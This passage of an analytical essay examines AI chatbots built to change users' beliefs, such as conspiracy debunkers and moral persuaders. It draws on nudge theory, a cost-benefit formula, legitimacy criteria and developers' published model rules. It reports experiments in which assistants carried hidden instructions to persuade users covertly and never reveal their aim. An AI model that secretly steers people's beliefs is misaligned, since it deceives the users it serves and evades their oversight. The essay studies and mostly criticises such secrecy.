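Cass Sunstein and the economist Richard Thaler, who popularized nudging, would limit paternalism by requiring that a nudge make people better off "as judged by themselves." A deployer who follows this test can't count an outcome as a benefit just because experts approve of it.

Sunstein (2017), in *Better Off, As Judged By Themselves*, thinks most cases are easy. Luke has heart disease and wants to take his medication but forgets, so he is glad his doctor sends him reminders. Ted wants to stop smoking but can't until the pictures on cigarette packs put him off. Each man already had his goal, and the nudge helped him reach it. A depressed person who asks a chatbot to help her question her harshest thoughts about herself is in much the same position.

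Sunstein compares this kind of help to a GPS device, which chooses the route to a destination the driver has set. The comparison fits the hesitant parent better than the conspiracy believer, who may think he already knows the truth and needs no help finding it.

In a reply with the same main title, the economist Robert Sugden (2017) doubts that a GPS is paternalistic at all, because people choose to use one. If all the expertise that people voluntarily hire is paternalistic, including that of mechanics and gardeners, the word means little. A parent who asks a chatbot about side effects has chosen to get information, but she hasn't chosen a chatbot that is trying to get her to book an appointment.

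The test can also approve more than one choice when people's judgments depend on how someone presents the options. Sunstein describes Thomas, who can't decide whether to have an operation. He will have it if his doctor stresses what he could lose without it, and decline if the doctor stresses what he could lose by having it, and he will be content either way. Sunstein accepts that in such cases the doctor has to consider directly which choice would be better for Thomas. The test still rules out any choice that Thomas would regret.

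Sugden objects that Thomas's contentment may not last, since Thomas might read a website that presents the risks the other way and wish he had chosen differently. Because his judgment changes with the presentation, the doctor can't use it to decide how to present the risks. A persuasive chatbot has the same problem, because it may have been designed partly to produce the user's approval afterwards.

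Sunstein and Sugden also disagree about whether people want this kind of help. Sunstein cites surveys in which large majorities in the United States and several other countries supported nudges toward healthy living. In Sunstein's own survey of about 200 people, 70% said they had some issue with self-control. Sugden replies that people may support a nudge because they think others need it. The question in Sunstein's survey also began by saying that many people have such issues, which Sugden calls "a classic nudge in itself."

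Sugden would rather see how many people use a tool that openly restrains them. At one British betting firm with 2.7 million online users, a "panic button" that temporarily locks gamblers out was used to lock about 3,000 accounts a week. A deployer could similarly offer people a chance to have a chatbot challenge their beliefs and count how many accept.

Sunstein (2026) applies these ideas to AI in *Liberal AI*, suggesting that AI "Choice Engines" could help people overcome biases and a lack of information while leaving them free to choose. Cosmos Institute's *Brave New Nudge* objects that these systems still steer people toward choices they wouldn't have made, even if they can opt out. Either way, a right to opt out is of little use to people who don't know that anyone is trying to persuade them.

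### A worked example

A simple formula makes the outcome-based argument easier to examine:

Net benefit = r[pg − (1 − p)h] − c

- r is the number of people the chatbot reaches.
- p is the chance that the belief it argues against is false.
- g is the average gain for each person reached if the belief is false.
- h is the average harm for each person reached if the belief is true.
- c is the cost in lost trust.

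The averages g and h include people who don't change their minds. All the numbers that follow are invented.

Suppose a chatbot reaches 100,000 people, and the deployer is 95% sure that the belief is false. If g is 1 and h is 3, talking people out of a true belief does three times as much harm as correcting a false one does good. The expected gain is 0.95 × 1 = 0.95 per person, and the expected harm is 0.05 × 3 = 0.15. The difference is 0.80 per person, or 80,000 in total, before subtracting c.

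With these values, the expected gain exceeds the expected harm only if p is above 0.75. A deployer can easily meet that threshold with a long-debunked theory, but might not with one about a recent event.

Now suppose that being open about the aim would halve the chatbot's effect. Fewer people would give up their beliefs, whether false or true, so g and h would both halve. The table shows the expected benefit before subtracting c.

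| Chance that the belief is false | Hidden aim | Open aim |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 96,000 | 48,000 |
| 95% | 80,000 | 40,000 |
| 80% | 20,000 | 10,000 |
| 75% | 0 | 0 |
| 60% | −60,000 | −30,000 |

If the deployer is 95% reliable, secrecy adds a benefit of 40,000, so it is worthwhile only if the harm from extra lost trust is below 40,000. If the deployer is 60% reliable, openness halves the damage. Openness protects against the deployer's mistakes and is most valuable to deployers who are less reliable than they think.

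The assumption that openness halves both numbers may overstate the benefit of secrecy. Users who know about the aim might check the chatbot's claims more carefully, and checking should weaken bad arguments more than good ones. If openness reduced g only to 0.8 but still halved h, the open chatbot would produce 68,500 at 95%, and secrecy would add just 11,500. *Just the Facts* found that telling people about the aim made no substantial difference. If that is true here, secrecy would add hardly anything.

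The formula leaves out any wrong in the method itself. If lies raised g without reducing trust too much, following the formula would mean lying, and it could even mean using force. Sunstein writes in *Paternalism and Behavioral Economics* that the philosopher Sarah Conly accepts something like this for coercion and would allow it whenever its benefits outweigh its drawbacks. People who find that conclusion unacceptable can still use the formula, but they have to decide separately which methods to rule out.

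### Eight weeks of hidden persuasion

*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested how much a deployer would gain by hiding persuasion in an ordinary assistant. The participants were 3,160 registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota, and the topic was universal basic income, a policy of regular cash payments to everyone. The chatbot argued against whatever each person already thought, so the experiment didn't aim at a good end, but it does show how hidden persuasion can work in practice.

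The researchers built an assistant that could search the web, write code and answer everyday questions. Participants first spent four weeks getting used to it. For the next eight weeks, one group's assistant had secret instructions to argue against their view of basic income when there was a natural opening, at most once per conversation and in only a sentence or two. Everyone else used an assistant without these instructions, and at the end some of them had one conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view.

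The eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved people's views by 0.034 standard deviations, or about 0.05 points on a five-point scale. The single open conversation moved them by 0.36 standard deviations, or about half a point.

This doesn't mean that openness made the chatbot ten times as persuasive, because basic income rarely came up in the hidden-persuasion group. After five weeks, only a third of that group had had a conversation that mentioned it. The researchers then added economic news and suggested topics to the app, but 40% of the group still never encountered it.

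The rarity of hidden persuasion explains only part of the gap. Velez and colleagues estimate that it moved the people who received it by 0.068 standard deviations, still less than a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. But those people received much less persuasion. The sentences that named basic income had a median total of 54 words in a hidden-persuasion conversation, compared with 212 in the open one. Many recipients had also seen those sentences days or weeks before the final survey, while people in the open conversation took the survey right after it.

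The two groups therefore differed in how much persuasion they got, when they got it, and whether it was obvious. To measure the effect of disclosure, researchers would have to give two groups the same conversation and tell only one group about the aim.

An earlier test on the same platform suggests that subtle persuasion can have a larger effect when the topic is certain to come up. The researchers paid participants to discuss social media with a chatbot that gave either a favorable or a balanced account of it. The favorable version moved people's views by 0.168 standard deviations more than the balanced one, and the difference was still 0.101 three weeks later.

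A deployer with good aims may achieve very little by hiding persuasion in a general assistant. If both g and h fell to a tenth of their values in the worked example, the benefit at 95% would fall from 80,000 to 8,000, and a fairly small loss of trust could cancel it. A chatbot that waited for users to raise a conspiracy theory and then discussed it at length would probably affect each of them more, but it would reach fewer people.

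Users in the hidden-persuasion group rated their assistant as slightly more biased and slightly more likely to be trying to persuade them than users of the ordinary assistant did. They were also slightly less willing to recommend it or keep using it. Each difference was between 0.12 and 0.15 points on a five-point scale. Their reported trust in the assistant and their use of it didn't detectably change.

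These harms are small, but they may be larger outside an experiment. The participants had agreed to a study in which they might encounter persuasive information. They were also reacting to what they noticed themselves, which is different from reading in the news that their assistant had been trying to change their beliefs for two months.

### What if the deployer is wrong?

An ordinary person who argues for a mistaken view can mislead only a few people, and others will probably argue back. A widely used chatbot can make the same mistake with everyone it talks to.

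The average in the worked example doesn't show this risk. If the chatbot targets one belief, it has a 95% chance of a gain of 100,000 and a 5% chance of a loss of 300,000, rather than helping 95,000 people and harming 5,000. The expected benefit is still 80,000, but many people would hesitate to accept a 1-in-20 chance of misleading everyone at once. A chatbot that discusses a different theory with each user spreads the risk, unless it makes the same kind of error each time.

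Mistakes can also be hard to discover. *Nudge and Democracy* (Crooked Timber, 2011) argues that planners who nudge people have no systematic way to find or learn from their errors, because ordinary people can't comment on the plans or correct them. Hidden persuasion makes this worse, because users can't complain about an aim they don't know about, and those the chatbot has convinced of something wrong won't point out the mistake.

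The error may also affect beliefs the deployer never considered. Someone who doesn't hear about MK Ultra might reach a more accurate view of the water supply but a less accurate view of how closely the public should watch the CIA.

A defender can reply that doing nothing also causes harm. If the deployer is right 95% of the time, staying silent leaves far more people with false beliefs than speaking would mislead. Deployers can also stick to questions where the evidence is overwhelming, and stop if new evidence appears.

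This is a good reply as long as the deployer's confidence is justified. But Ahlstrom-Vij's argument starts from the fact that people overestimate their own reasoning, and the people who run health services and AI companies presumably do too. In the worked example, a deployer who feels 95% sure but is right only 70% of the time would do more harm than good.

Mill thought the strongest argument against public interference in people's personal affairs was that the public will probably interfere wrongly and in the wrong place. Lichtenberg (2016), in *For Your Own Good*, doubts that this supports a complete ban on paternalism. Mill also assumed that people understand their own circumstances far better than anyone else does, but overconfidence, self-deception and missing information often keep them from seeing what is good for them. Lichtenberg suggests that, at most, someone who cares about results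 could favor a general rule against paternalism on the grounds that nobody can reliably identify the exceptions.

A rule against hidden persuasion is easier to defend on these grounds than a rule against all uninvited persuasion. Deployers could still argue openly for what they believe, and the people they argue with could help catch the deployers' mistakes.

### Bad ends and lost trust

A deployer who builds a chatbot to correct false beliefs has also built most of what is needed to spread them. In the experiments on conspiracy theories, changing the instructions was often enough to make the chatbot promote them. Clark (2026) reports in *Import AI 462* that Hackenburg and colleagues concluded the remaining question is how, where and "on whose behalf" people will use AI's ability to persuade. Sunstein (2024) similarly warns in *Choice engines and paternalistic AI* that self-interested actors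 might exploit people's biases through AI that helps consumers choose.

One reply is that bad actors already have the technology. Velez and colleagues recall that in May 2025 the chatbot Grok began bringing up a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa in conversations about baseball and sinus treatments. A health service wouldn't stop anyone from using chatbots this way by giving up its own vaccine chatbot.

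The reply works for persuasion in general but less well for secrecy. If reputable organizations always say when their chatbots are trying to persuade people, regulators and journalists can look for hidden aims as a sign that something is wrong. If they hide their aims too, anyone caught doing so can claim good intentions.

Secrecy can also damage trust in AI systems that were not involved. If people learn that a popular assistant has been quietly correcting their views on vaccines, they may start to question its advice on medication or money, and to wonder what other companies' assistants are doing. The people it was supposed to help, those who already distrust health authorities, may react most strongly.

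A deployer will tend to underestimate this harm because much of it falls on other people, including doctors whose patients stop believing accurate information. The harm is also easy to ignore while the secret is kept. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that there is a 25% chance the public finds out, and that discovery would do 200,000 in harm through lost trust. The expected harm is then 50,000, more than the 40,000 that secrecy added in the worked example.

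Some loss of trust would be good. People often can't tell a chatbot's false claims from its true ones, so many may already trust it too much. Losing trust does harm when people become suspicious of reliable and unreliable advice alike, because they lose the benefit of the reliable advice.

### Would something less intrusive do as well?

Public health ethics has a useful test for cases like these. If two measures would achieve about the same result, officials should choose the one that interferes less with people. People who care only about outcomes can usually accept this test because it doesn't require giving up good results.

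If a leaflet is available, a deployer should compare a hidden chatbot with the leaflet rather than with doing nothing. Suppose the leaflet would produce 70,000 of the 80,000 in the worked example. The chatbot then adds only 10,000, and the deployer has to weigh that gain against the lost trust and the intrusion.

Based on the trials, the test may favor a leaflet for vaccines and a chatbot for conspiracy theories. Even for conspiracy theories, a deployer could start by asking people to reflect on their own, then offer a chatbot conversation to those who want more. Meyer, Enders and colleagues (2024) tested this kind of unaided reflection alongside their "street epistemologist" chatbot.

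Secrecy has to pass the test separately, because evidence that a chatbot works better than a leaflet doesn't show that hiding the chatbot's aim makes it work better. The basic income experiment, treated as a choice between two practical strategies, also counts against secrecy. Eight weeks of hidden persuasion intruded on people's conversations for much longer than one open discussion did, and changed their views much less.

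Some writers have argued that openness and evidence won't work on people who reject mainstream science, because such people believe what helps them fit in with their friends. These writers conclude that science communicators should borrow methods from advertising that bypass people's awareness. A post on the blog Justice Everywhere argues for taking this conclusion less seriously. The conspiracy experiments support the post, since evidence mattered most in those conversations.

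Even plain information can steer people, so it can be hard to tell which method is less intrusive. Lichtenberg retells a story about a lawyer whose client, Mrs. Jones, had to decide whether to accept a plea deal over a minor traffic accident. The lawyer wanted the choice to be hers, so he listed the advantages and then the disadvantages, and ended by saying that the deal wouldn't be "total justice." She was ready to refuse. A more experienced colleague then covered the same considerations in a different order, saying a little more about the small risk of jail, and she accepted.

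Whoever writes a vaccine leaflet also has to choose what to include and in what order, but everyone gets the same leaflet, so other people can criticize it. A chatbot's arguments may be arranged for one person and appear only in a single private conversation. Deployers could reduce this difference by publishing the chatbot's instructions and letting users save their conversations and show them to a doctor or a friend.

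The test is less decisive when the gentler method works somewhat less well. A health service might reasonably accept a small loss of effect to be open with parents, but the choice would be harder if openness left many more children unprotected. The service should run the open version and measure the difference before claiming to face that choice.

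## Who may decide which beliefs an AI should change?

On the procedural view, a deployer with a true conclusion and honest arguments also needs the standing to choose which beliefs to change, and must make that choice in a way that the people affected can see and challenge. An accountant who correctly works out what her neighbors owe in tax still has no right to collect it. Similarly, a company may be right that a theory is false and still lack the standing to campaign against it in millions of private conversations.

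The procedural objection goes further than the argument that openness protects people from a deployer's mistakes. If a deployer never made mistakes, that argument would lose its force, but the procedural objection would remain because it is about who gets to decide.

### Four requirements

Political philosophers developed the ideas behind this view for governments, which can force people to obey. The ideas apply to a chatbot only by analogy, because it can't force anyone to believe anything. Together they suggest four requirements: authorization, publicity, a way to contest the decision, and accountability.

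A deployer has authorization if someone entitled to decide has given it a task that covers the belief in question. This condition draws on the idea of public justification. In *Political Liberalism* (1993), the philosopher John Rawls held that political power is legitimate only when it follows a constitution whose essentials all citizens could reasonably be expected to endorse. Citizens disagree about religion and morality, so an official who says only "my view is correct" hasn't given them a reason they can share. The reasons a debunking chatbot gives a user for dropping a theory don't justify the deployment itself, though a defender might argue that they do. They don't explain why the deployer chose to argue against this belief, or why the choice was the deployer's to make.

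Publicity means that anyone can find out what the deployer aims to do and how it chooses its targets. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), Rawls required that people be able to know the principles that govern their society, an idea he traced to Immanuel Kant. The utilitarian Henry Sidgwick had argued instead that it can be right to do in secret what it would be wrong to recommend openly.

In 2009, Sunstein and the legal scholar Adrian Vermeule suggested, much as Sidgwick had, that government agents might join online groups, sometimes anonymously, to raise doubts about conspiracy theories. Citizens can hardly accept or reject such a policy if it depends on their not knowing when it is in use.

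The requirement that people can contest the choice comes from deliberative democracy, the view that decisions get their authority from public reasoning among the people they affect. In *Democracy and Disagreement* (1996), Amy Gutmann and Dennis Thompson treat even well-made decisions as provisional, because new arguments may show they were wrong. For a chatbot, this means that someone who thinks the deployer chose the wrong belief to change must be able to complain to a person who can reverse the choice. Arguing with the chatbot doesn't meet this requirement, because the chatbot can't rewrite its own instructions.

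Accountability means that an identifiable person or body must answer for the results and can face consequences. Norman Daniels and James Sabin combined several of these ideas in a proposal for rationing medical treatment. Health services and insurers would have to publish their decisions, give reasons that fair-minded people would consider relevant, and hear appeals, and there would be some way to enforce these requirements. Rationing is a helpful comparison because people who disagree about which treatments to fund may still agree on a fair way to decide.

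### One chatbot, five deployers

Suppose five deployers run the same debunking chatbot, with the same instructions and the same facts. The table shows how each would typically do.

| Deployer | Authorization | Publicity | Way to contest | Accountability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University | Passes for a study | Partly passes | Passes | Passes |
| Health ministry | Passes on health | Passes if it publishes the instructions | Passes | Passes, unless it is the accused |
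| AI company, through a general assistant | Fails | Partly passes | Mostly fails | Mostly fails |
| Campaign group | Passes when it speaks in its own name | Passes if it identifies itself | Partly passes | Partly passes |
| Worried relative | Passes within the relationship | Passes if open about it | Passes | Passes informally |

A university has an ethics board's approval for the study and participants who volunteered for it. Its weak point is publicity if participants are told that the AI is neutral, as they are in the standard conspiracy experiment. Outsiders can check the work, though, and the researchers corrected their 2024 data after errors were found. But the university's authority would not extend to leaving the chatbot online as a public service, because an ethics board decides whether a study treats its volunteers acceptably, and nobody has asked it to decide what the public should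 believe.

The health ministry has a legal responsibility for public health and answers to elected politicians. That responsibility covers rumors about vaccines but not theories about who destroyed the World Trade Center. The ministry's authority is also doubtful when a theory accuses the ministry itself. From 1932 to 1972, the US Public Health Service withheld treatment from Black men with syphilis in and around Tuskegee, Alabama, and misled them about it, to study the disease. If the Service had run a chatbot in 1970, the chatbot might have assured worried patients that government doctors would never do such a thing. A ministry could reduce this risk by letting an independent body choose which beliefs to target whenever the ministry's conduct is in question.

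The AI company probably has the widest reach of the five and the weakest mandate. When someone asks its assistant whether the moon landing was real, the company needs no special authority to answer honestly, because the user asked. A plan to lower belief that the landing was faked among everyone who mentions the theory is different, because users came for help with their own tasks and no public body gave the company the job. Users can switch to another assistant, but they have no reason to if they don't know about the plan.

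For a campaign group, authorization can't mean permission from the state, because nobody needs a mandate to hand out leaflets. Freedom of speech gives the group enough standing to argue openly for its own views, but not to present the chatbot as a neutral information service. The group would also need to publish the chatbot's instructions, so that its opponents could reply to what the chatbot tells people in private.

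The relative might be a woman whose father spends his evenings watching videos about a secret world government. She holds no office, but she has known him all her life, and few people would say his beliefs are none of her business. If she sends him a link to the chatbot and tells him why, he can refuse or argue back, and she has to live with his reaction, so it would be absurd to require an appeals procedure too. But if she secretly adds instructions to the assistant on his phone, she gives up the standing their relationship gave her, because he doesn't know the arguments come from her.

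The comparison suggests that the requirements for a deployer should become more formal as it reaches more people and becomes harder to avoid. A daughter owes her father an honest conversation, while a company that talks to a large part of the population owes people something closer to what they expect from a public institution.

### Is "conspiracy theory" a fair target?

Permission to correct conspiracy theories isn't much use unless someone can say which theories those are. In *Just Asking Questions*, FitzGerald, Riedlinger and colleagues (2026) cite the most common definition, Sunstein and Vermeule's, which is an effort to explain an event or practice by "the machinations of powerful people" who try to conceal their role. True accounts of Watergate, the Tuskegee study and MK Ultra all fit this definition.

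Philosophers such as M R. X. Dentith and Charles Pigden think that calling something a conspiracy theory gives no information about whether it is true. They reason that a conspiracy theory is any theory that explains something by a conspiracy, and historians have documented many real conspiracies. So a theory isn't false or irrational just because it belongs to the category, and people should judge each one on its own evidence, a position called particularism. Generalists reply that the class as a whole deserves suspicion, for instance because believers can dismiss any contrary evidence as part of the cover-up.

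Particularists can accept a chatbot that argues against a specific false claim, but they object to choosing targets by category, which is roughly what the standard conspiracy experiment did. The model had to argue against whatever theory a participant named, even if the conspiracy was real. The version that asked the model only for accurate information is closer to what particularists would want, because it leaves the conclusion open until the model has considered the evidence.

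Even careful researchers can find it hard to separate debunked beliefs from defensible ones. FitzGerald and colleagues asked seven chatbots about nine conspiracy theories in late 2024, and described five as comprehensively debunked. One of the five was that someone other than Lee Harvey Oswald assassinated President Kennedy. In 1979, a committee of the US House of Representatives concluded that Oswald fired the fatal shots but that there had probably been a conspiracy. It relied heavily on a sound recording, which a panel of scientists later found didn't support a conspiracy. The committee was probably wrong, but someone who agrees with it holds a more defensible belief than someone who thinks Oswald was innocent. A chatbot told to debunk "the JFK conspiracy theory" might treat the two beliefs alike.

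The chatbots in the audit differed markedly in how much they promoted or challenged conspiracy theories. FitzGerald and colleagues describe the safeguards as very selective. The companies seemed especially concerned about their products appearing racist, and seemed to pay particular attention to theories about national traumas such as the September 11 attacks. Newer products have replaced these chatbots, but the audit shows how companies can fail to make their rules public. The companies had no clear policy statements on conspiracy theories, so the researchers had to infer the rules from the chatbots' replies.

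A deployer might say it can leave these judgments to experts. The philosopher Neil Levy has argued that people should generally accept the explanations of properly constituted authorities, meaning communities of investigators who check one another's work. When engineers, historians and journalists in many countries independently reach the same conclusion, their agreement is a much better basis for a judgment than the deployer's own opinion. Leaving the judgment to experts works well for the moon landing and for the safety of long-used vaccines.

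Expert consensus is less helpful when the experts are the ones accused, as in Tuskegee, or when they haven't had time to investigate. In February 2021, Facebook began removing posts that said the COVID-19 virus was man-made. It stopped in May, just after President Biden ordered intelligence agencies to look again at where the virus came from. Even without believing the claim, Facebook could see that it had treated an open question as settled.

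Expert consensus can also be narrower than the belief a deployer wants to change. Engineers agree about what heat does to steel, but they aren't experts on how far to trust the government. FitzGerald and colleagues cite Dentith's concern that debunking can alienate communities by showing too little understanding of their real worries. A defensible target would therefore be a specific claim that independent experts reject, and the deployer would need to stop targeting it if those experts came to accept it.

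### May an AI target values too?

Experts have less authority over values than over facts. Scientists can estimate how often a vaccine causes a serious reaction, but their expertise doesn't settle how to weigh a parent's freedom against other children's safety. Two studies from April 2026 suggest that chatbots can shift moral judgments as well as factual ones.

Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, built two chatbots on GPT-4o. One argued from deontology, which judges actions by moral rules, and the other from utilitarianism, which judges them by their consequences for overall well-being. In the first experiment, 124 people answered 20 moral dilemmas alone. A week later they discussed the same dilemmas with one of the chatbots and answered again, and two weeks after that they answered alone again. The researchers estimated how strongly each person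 leaned toward each kind of reasoning by comparing their answers to dilemmas in which causing harm produced a better overall result with their answers to dilemmas in which it didn't.

People moved toward the theory their chatbot defended. Right after the discussions, the two groups differed by 0.90 standard deviations in deontological leaning and 0.98 in utilitarian leaning. Two weeks later, these differences had shrunk by about 40% and 25%, to 0.53 and 0.73, though Lyu and colleagues describe this as slight decay. The final test also repeated the dilemmas that participants had discussed with the chatbot, so some may have remembered a verdict on a particular case without adopting the principle behind it.

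The second experiment, with 274 Americans, tested whether the change carried over to politics. Some participants answered the dilemmas without a chatbot, and everyone then rated 11 proposed policies, including mandatory vaccination, gun restrictions and legal euthanasia. The deontological chatbot strengthened people's deontological leanings, and the analysis linked that change to less support for 10 of the policies and less willingness to vote for each of the 11. It found no such link for the utilitarian chatbot.

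The chatbots hadn't tried to persuade anyone about the policies. If the result holds up, a developer could make people less willing to accept compulsory vaccination just by giving an assistant a strict moral code. But the analysis estimates the chatbots' effect on views through only one route, and it assumes nothing else explains the link between people's moral leanings and their politics. It doesn't show how much support for each policy changed overall.

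In the other study, *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) hid the persuasion from participants. The final sample of 53 people, recruited at the University of Hong Kong, rated how immoral eight acts were on a scale from 1 to 9. One act was a manager promoting a relative who performed poorly. After each rating, participants had a five-minute conversation. Four of these were about the act, with a chatbot that argued for a milder judgment if the person's rating was above 5 and a harsher one if it was below. The other four were small talk about subjects such as cats and dogs. The persuading chatbot's instructions described it as having a "neutral position" and told it never to reveal which way it was pushing.

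The average rating rose from 3.2 to 4.4 when the chatbot argued for a harsher judgment and fell from 7.5 to 7.0 when it argued for a milder one. Among the 47 people who returned about two weeks later, ratings had moved slightly further in the same directions. The amount of punishment people wanted changed little and inconsistently.

The immediate shift looks real, because ratings of similar acts didn't move after small talk. The evidence that it lasted is weaker, because the chatbot always pushed ratings toward the middle of the scale, where extreme ratings tend to drift anyway. By the follow-up, high ratings in the small-talk condition had fallen too, so drift could explain some of the apparent lasting effect.

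Teng and colleagues also conclude that participants were unaware of the influence, because participants rated the persuading chatbot about as likable and convincing as the other one. But people can like someone they know is trying to persuade them, so these ratings don't show whether participants noticed the influence.

None of this rules out trying to change people's values. Some moral questions are more settled than many factual ones, and few people would want an AI to be neutral about slavery. Schools openly teach children not to bully classmates of another religion, and parents and voters broadly accept that.

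Philosophers who know all the main arguments still disagree about whether deontology or utilitarianism is right. A deployer that favors one therefore has no consensus to point to, and it can't justify its choice to people who reasonably favor the other. On questions like these, the best source of authorization is the person whose values are at stake. *Positive Alignment* (Laukkonen, Krier et al., 2026) distinguishes "consented guidance," in which users authorize a system to help them live up to their own higher goals, from "technocratic imposition," in which someone else sets the goals for them. If a woman asks a chatbot to help her become more forgiving, she has chosen that value herself, but a company that decides its users should be more forgiving has made the choice for them.

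### What developers' own rules allow

The companies that build the models have published rules on some of these questions. OpenAI's are in a document called the Model Spec. *Introducing the Model Spec* lists "Don't try to change anyone's mind" as a default in the first version, from May 2024. By February 2025 the document had a broader principle, which *Sharing the latest Model Spec* summarizes as helping users make their own decisions without steering them toward an agenda.

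The October 2025 edition (OpenAI, 2025) separates correcting people from trying to persuade them. A model may explain that a theory has no factual evidence behind it, but it shouldn't "try to persuade the user" unless the user asks. For example, if someone writes that taxes are bad and invites the model to change their mind, it should make the case for taxes. The model also may not adopt its own goals, such as acting as an enforcer of morality. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* report a further revision in August 2026 that clarified how models should handle false or unsupported premises.

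These limits protect users less when another business builds a product on the model. By default, the model must not pursue hidden goals without disclosure and consent, but under the October 2025 rules the business can give that consent instead of the user. In one of OpenAI's examples, a developer tells the model to answer as an opponent of affirmative action, and OpenAI notes that the user may not know this. OpenAI's usage policies forbid some kinds of intentional deception, but a debunking chatbot with a hidden aim could still be consistent with the Model Spec if its developer had asked for it.

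*Claude's constitution*, which Anthropic published in January 2026 for its model Claude, focuses more on the kind of influence than on who requested it. It asks Claude to be wary of promoting its own views and to support people's independent thinking, partly because Claude talks with so many people. Where the evidence is clear, Claude should say so plainly, even to someone who won't like it. It should be more reserved on questions where informed people disagree because their values differ or the evidence is ambiguous.

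The constitution also treats influence that Claude wouldn't be comfortable disclosing as a sign that something has gone wrong. Businesses can restrict what Claude does for users, but they can't have it manipulate users against their interests. That rule alone might not stop a hidden debunking campaign, because a well-meaning deployer could claim that the campaign serves users' interests. The disclosure test is more useful here because it depends on whether the influence could be open, not on whether it does good. But it relies on the model to recognize the problem, and the model may lack information about what the deployer has told users.

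### Do published rules give a company legitimacy?

Published rules meet part of the publicity requirement. Users and journalists can compare them with what a model does, instead of guessing the rules from its replies. The rules are general, though, so someone who reads the Model Spec will learn that a developer can give a chatbot a hidden point of view, but not whether the chatbot they are using has one.

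Rules are also hard to check if they leave a lot to the model's judgment. Anthropic generally prefers good judgment to strict rules, and accepts that this means some loss of "predictability, transparency, and evaluability." Outsiders need those qualities to hold a company to what it has said. Shany adds, in an article for Oxford's AI ethics institute, *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article*, that the constitution includes little about how Anthropic uses it in training, where the company's more specific guidelines come from, or which of them take priority. OpenAI acknowledged in October 2025 that the models in its products didn't yet fully follow the Model Spec.

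Authorization is a bigger problem, because publishing a rule doesn't give anyone the right to make it. OpenAI asked about 1,000 people for their reactions to model behavior and proposed rules, and it reports that a September 2025 revision drew on a public consultation it calls Collective Alignment. This is better than asking nobody, but the company chose whom to ask and which suggestions to adopt, so the public could only advise.

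OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) argues that training models on the company's own idea of what is good for society would put OpenAI in the position of ruling on morality. That is a reason for restraint, but the company still has to choose what its models do when nobody has given them instructions.

Critics of Anthropic's constitution have suggested ways to constrain the company. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, wants Anthropic to commit to consulting at least Amanda Askell, an Anthropic philosopher, and the latest Claude Opus model about every change, and to say publicly if it overrides either of them. This would make changes more visible, although both would be consulted from inside Anthropic. Wimmer, Ferentinos and colleagues, in *Claude's AI Constitution Series*, recommend basing the constitution's undefined ethical terms on human rights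 law. Outsiders could then judge the company by a standard that it didn't write and can't amend. But human rights law is too general to settle whether a chatbot should argue with someone who doubts the moon landing.

Companies can also appeal to competition. OpenAI gives developers broad freedom partly because it expects those who impose overly restrictive rules on users to do worse in an open market. Competition may discourage restrictions that users notice, such as a chatbot's refusal to discuss anything except recipes, but users won't leave because of a persuasive aim they don't know about.

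A company that follows good published rules therefore has a stronger claim to answer users' questions honestly, even when the answers contradict what they believe. But following those rules doesn't give it the authority to choose which beliefs a campaign should change. That would require a request from the user or a mandate from a body that the public can hold to account, with someone outside the company able to hear complaints.

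### Fair procedures can approve bad aims

A procedure can meet all four requirements and produce a terrible decision. In 1924, Virginia's elected legislature passed a law that let the state sterilize people it considered unfit. The law was public, opponents challenged it in court, and the US Supreme Court upheld it in 1927. A legislature could just as openly approve a chatbot that tries to persuade gay teenagers that they should be straight, and it could set up an office to hear appeals.

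Defenders of the procedural view can reply that a deployer needs more than legitimacy. They can say that the aim must also be good and the method respectful, and that some rights should hold regardless of any vote. But they then have to give up the idea that procedures could replace the other views. If some aims are wrong whatever the procedure, somebody has to identify them on other grounds.

But the other views can't replace procedures either. Everyone agrees that an AI should promote only good aims, and the people who would build the chatbot for gay teenagers think their aim is good. When people disagree about which aims are good, a rule to promote good aims lets whoever controls the chatbot decide. Public decisions and appeals at least give the people who lose the argument a way to reopen it. Critics could press states to repeal their sterilization laws because the laws were public, and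 most states eventually repealed them.

Procedures can also be slow. A health ministry can't hold a six-month consultation on each new rumor during an epidemic. It could instead get advance approval for a type of target, such as false claims about treatments that are killing people, and have an independent body review each use of that approval afterwards.

### Saying nothing also influences people

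The procedural view seems to assume that an AI without a mandate can stay out of the argument, but OpenAI says that refusing to discuss a polarizing topic "is itself a form of agenda" because it implicitly endorses the status quo. An assistant that changes the subject whenever someone mentions vaccines leaves false beliefs about them uncorrected. An assistant that gives equal space to both sides of a settled question makes the weaker side look stronger than it is.

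The experiments on moral judgment make it harder to say who may decide which beliefs an AI should change. Lyu and colleagues point out that developers give models moral principles to control how the models behave, but users may adopt the same principles. A developer can't avoid this by leaving the principles out, because a model that discusses a dilemma has to emphasize some considerations over others.

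Even if an AI can't avoid influencing what people believe, that doesn't entitle its deployer to push any belief it likes. Every newspaper has to choose what goes on its front page, and readers still distinguish that from secretly running a campaign. If some influence is unavoidable, developers have more reason to publish their defaults and let people challenge them. They can also choose defaults that leave more of the reasoning to the user. On a contested moral question, an assistant could explain what each side considers important and ask the user which of these matter to them. On a factual question, it could answer directly and show its evidence.

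Lyu and colleagues ask whether models should instead adapt to each user's own moral framework. Laukkonen and colleagues, who include researchers at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, similarly want users and communities to be able to shape the systems they use. They favor many legitimate centers of oversight, so that no single institution decides what is good for everyone.

This would make imposition less likely, but a group that believes in a conspiracy theory could also choose an assistant that confirms it. One response is to let communities choose the values their assistants start from, but to hold every assistant to the same standards of evidence. A religious school and a secular one could then have assistants that give different advice about how to live but the same account of what is in a vaccine. The four requirements would also apply to whoever sets those standards, probably more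 strictly than to any single deployer, because their mistakes would affect every assistant.

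## What counts as consent to being persuaded?

People consent to persuasion when they know who wants to change their mind, on what subject and in which direction, and when they are able to decide and free to refuse. They don't need to know the arguments in advance. Most agreements that people click or sign cover less than this, so a deployer who relies on one may have permission only to talk with people, not to persuade them.

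### Applying the conditions of valid consent

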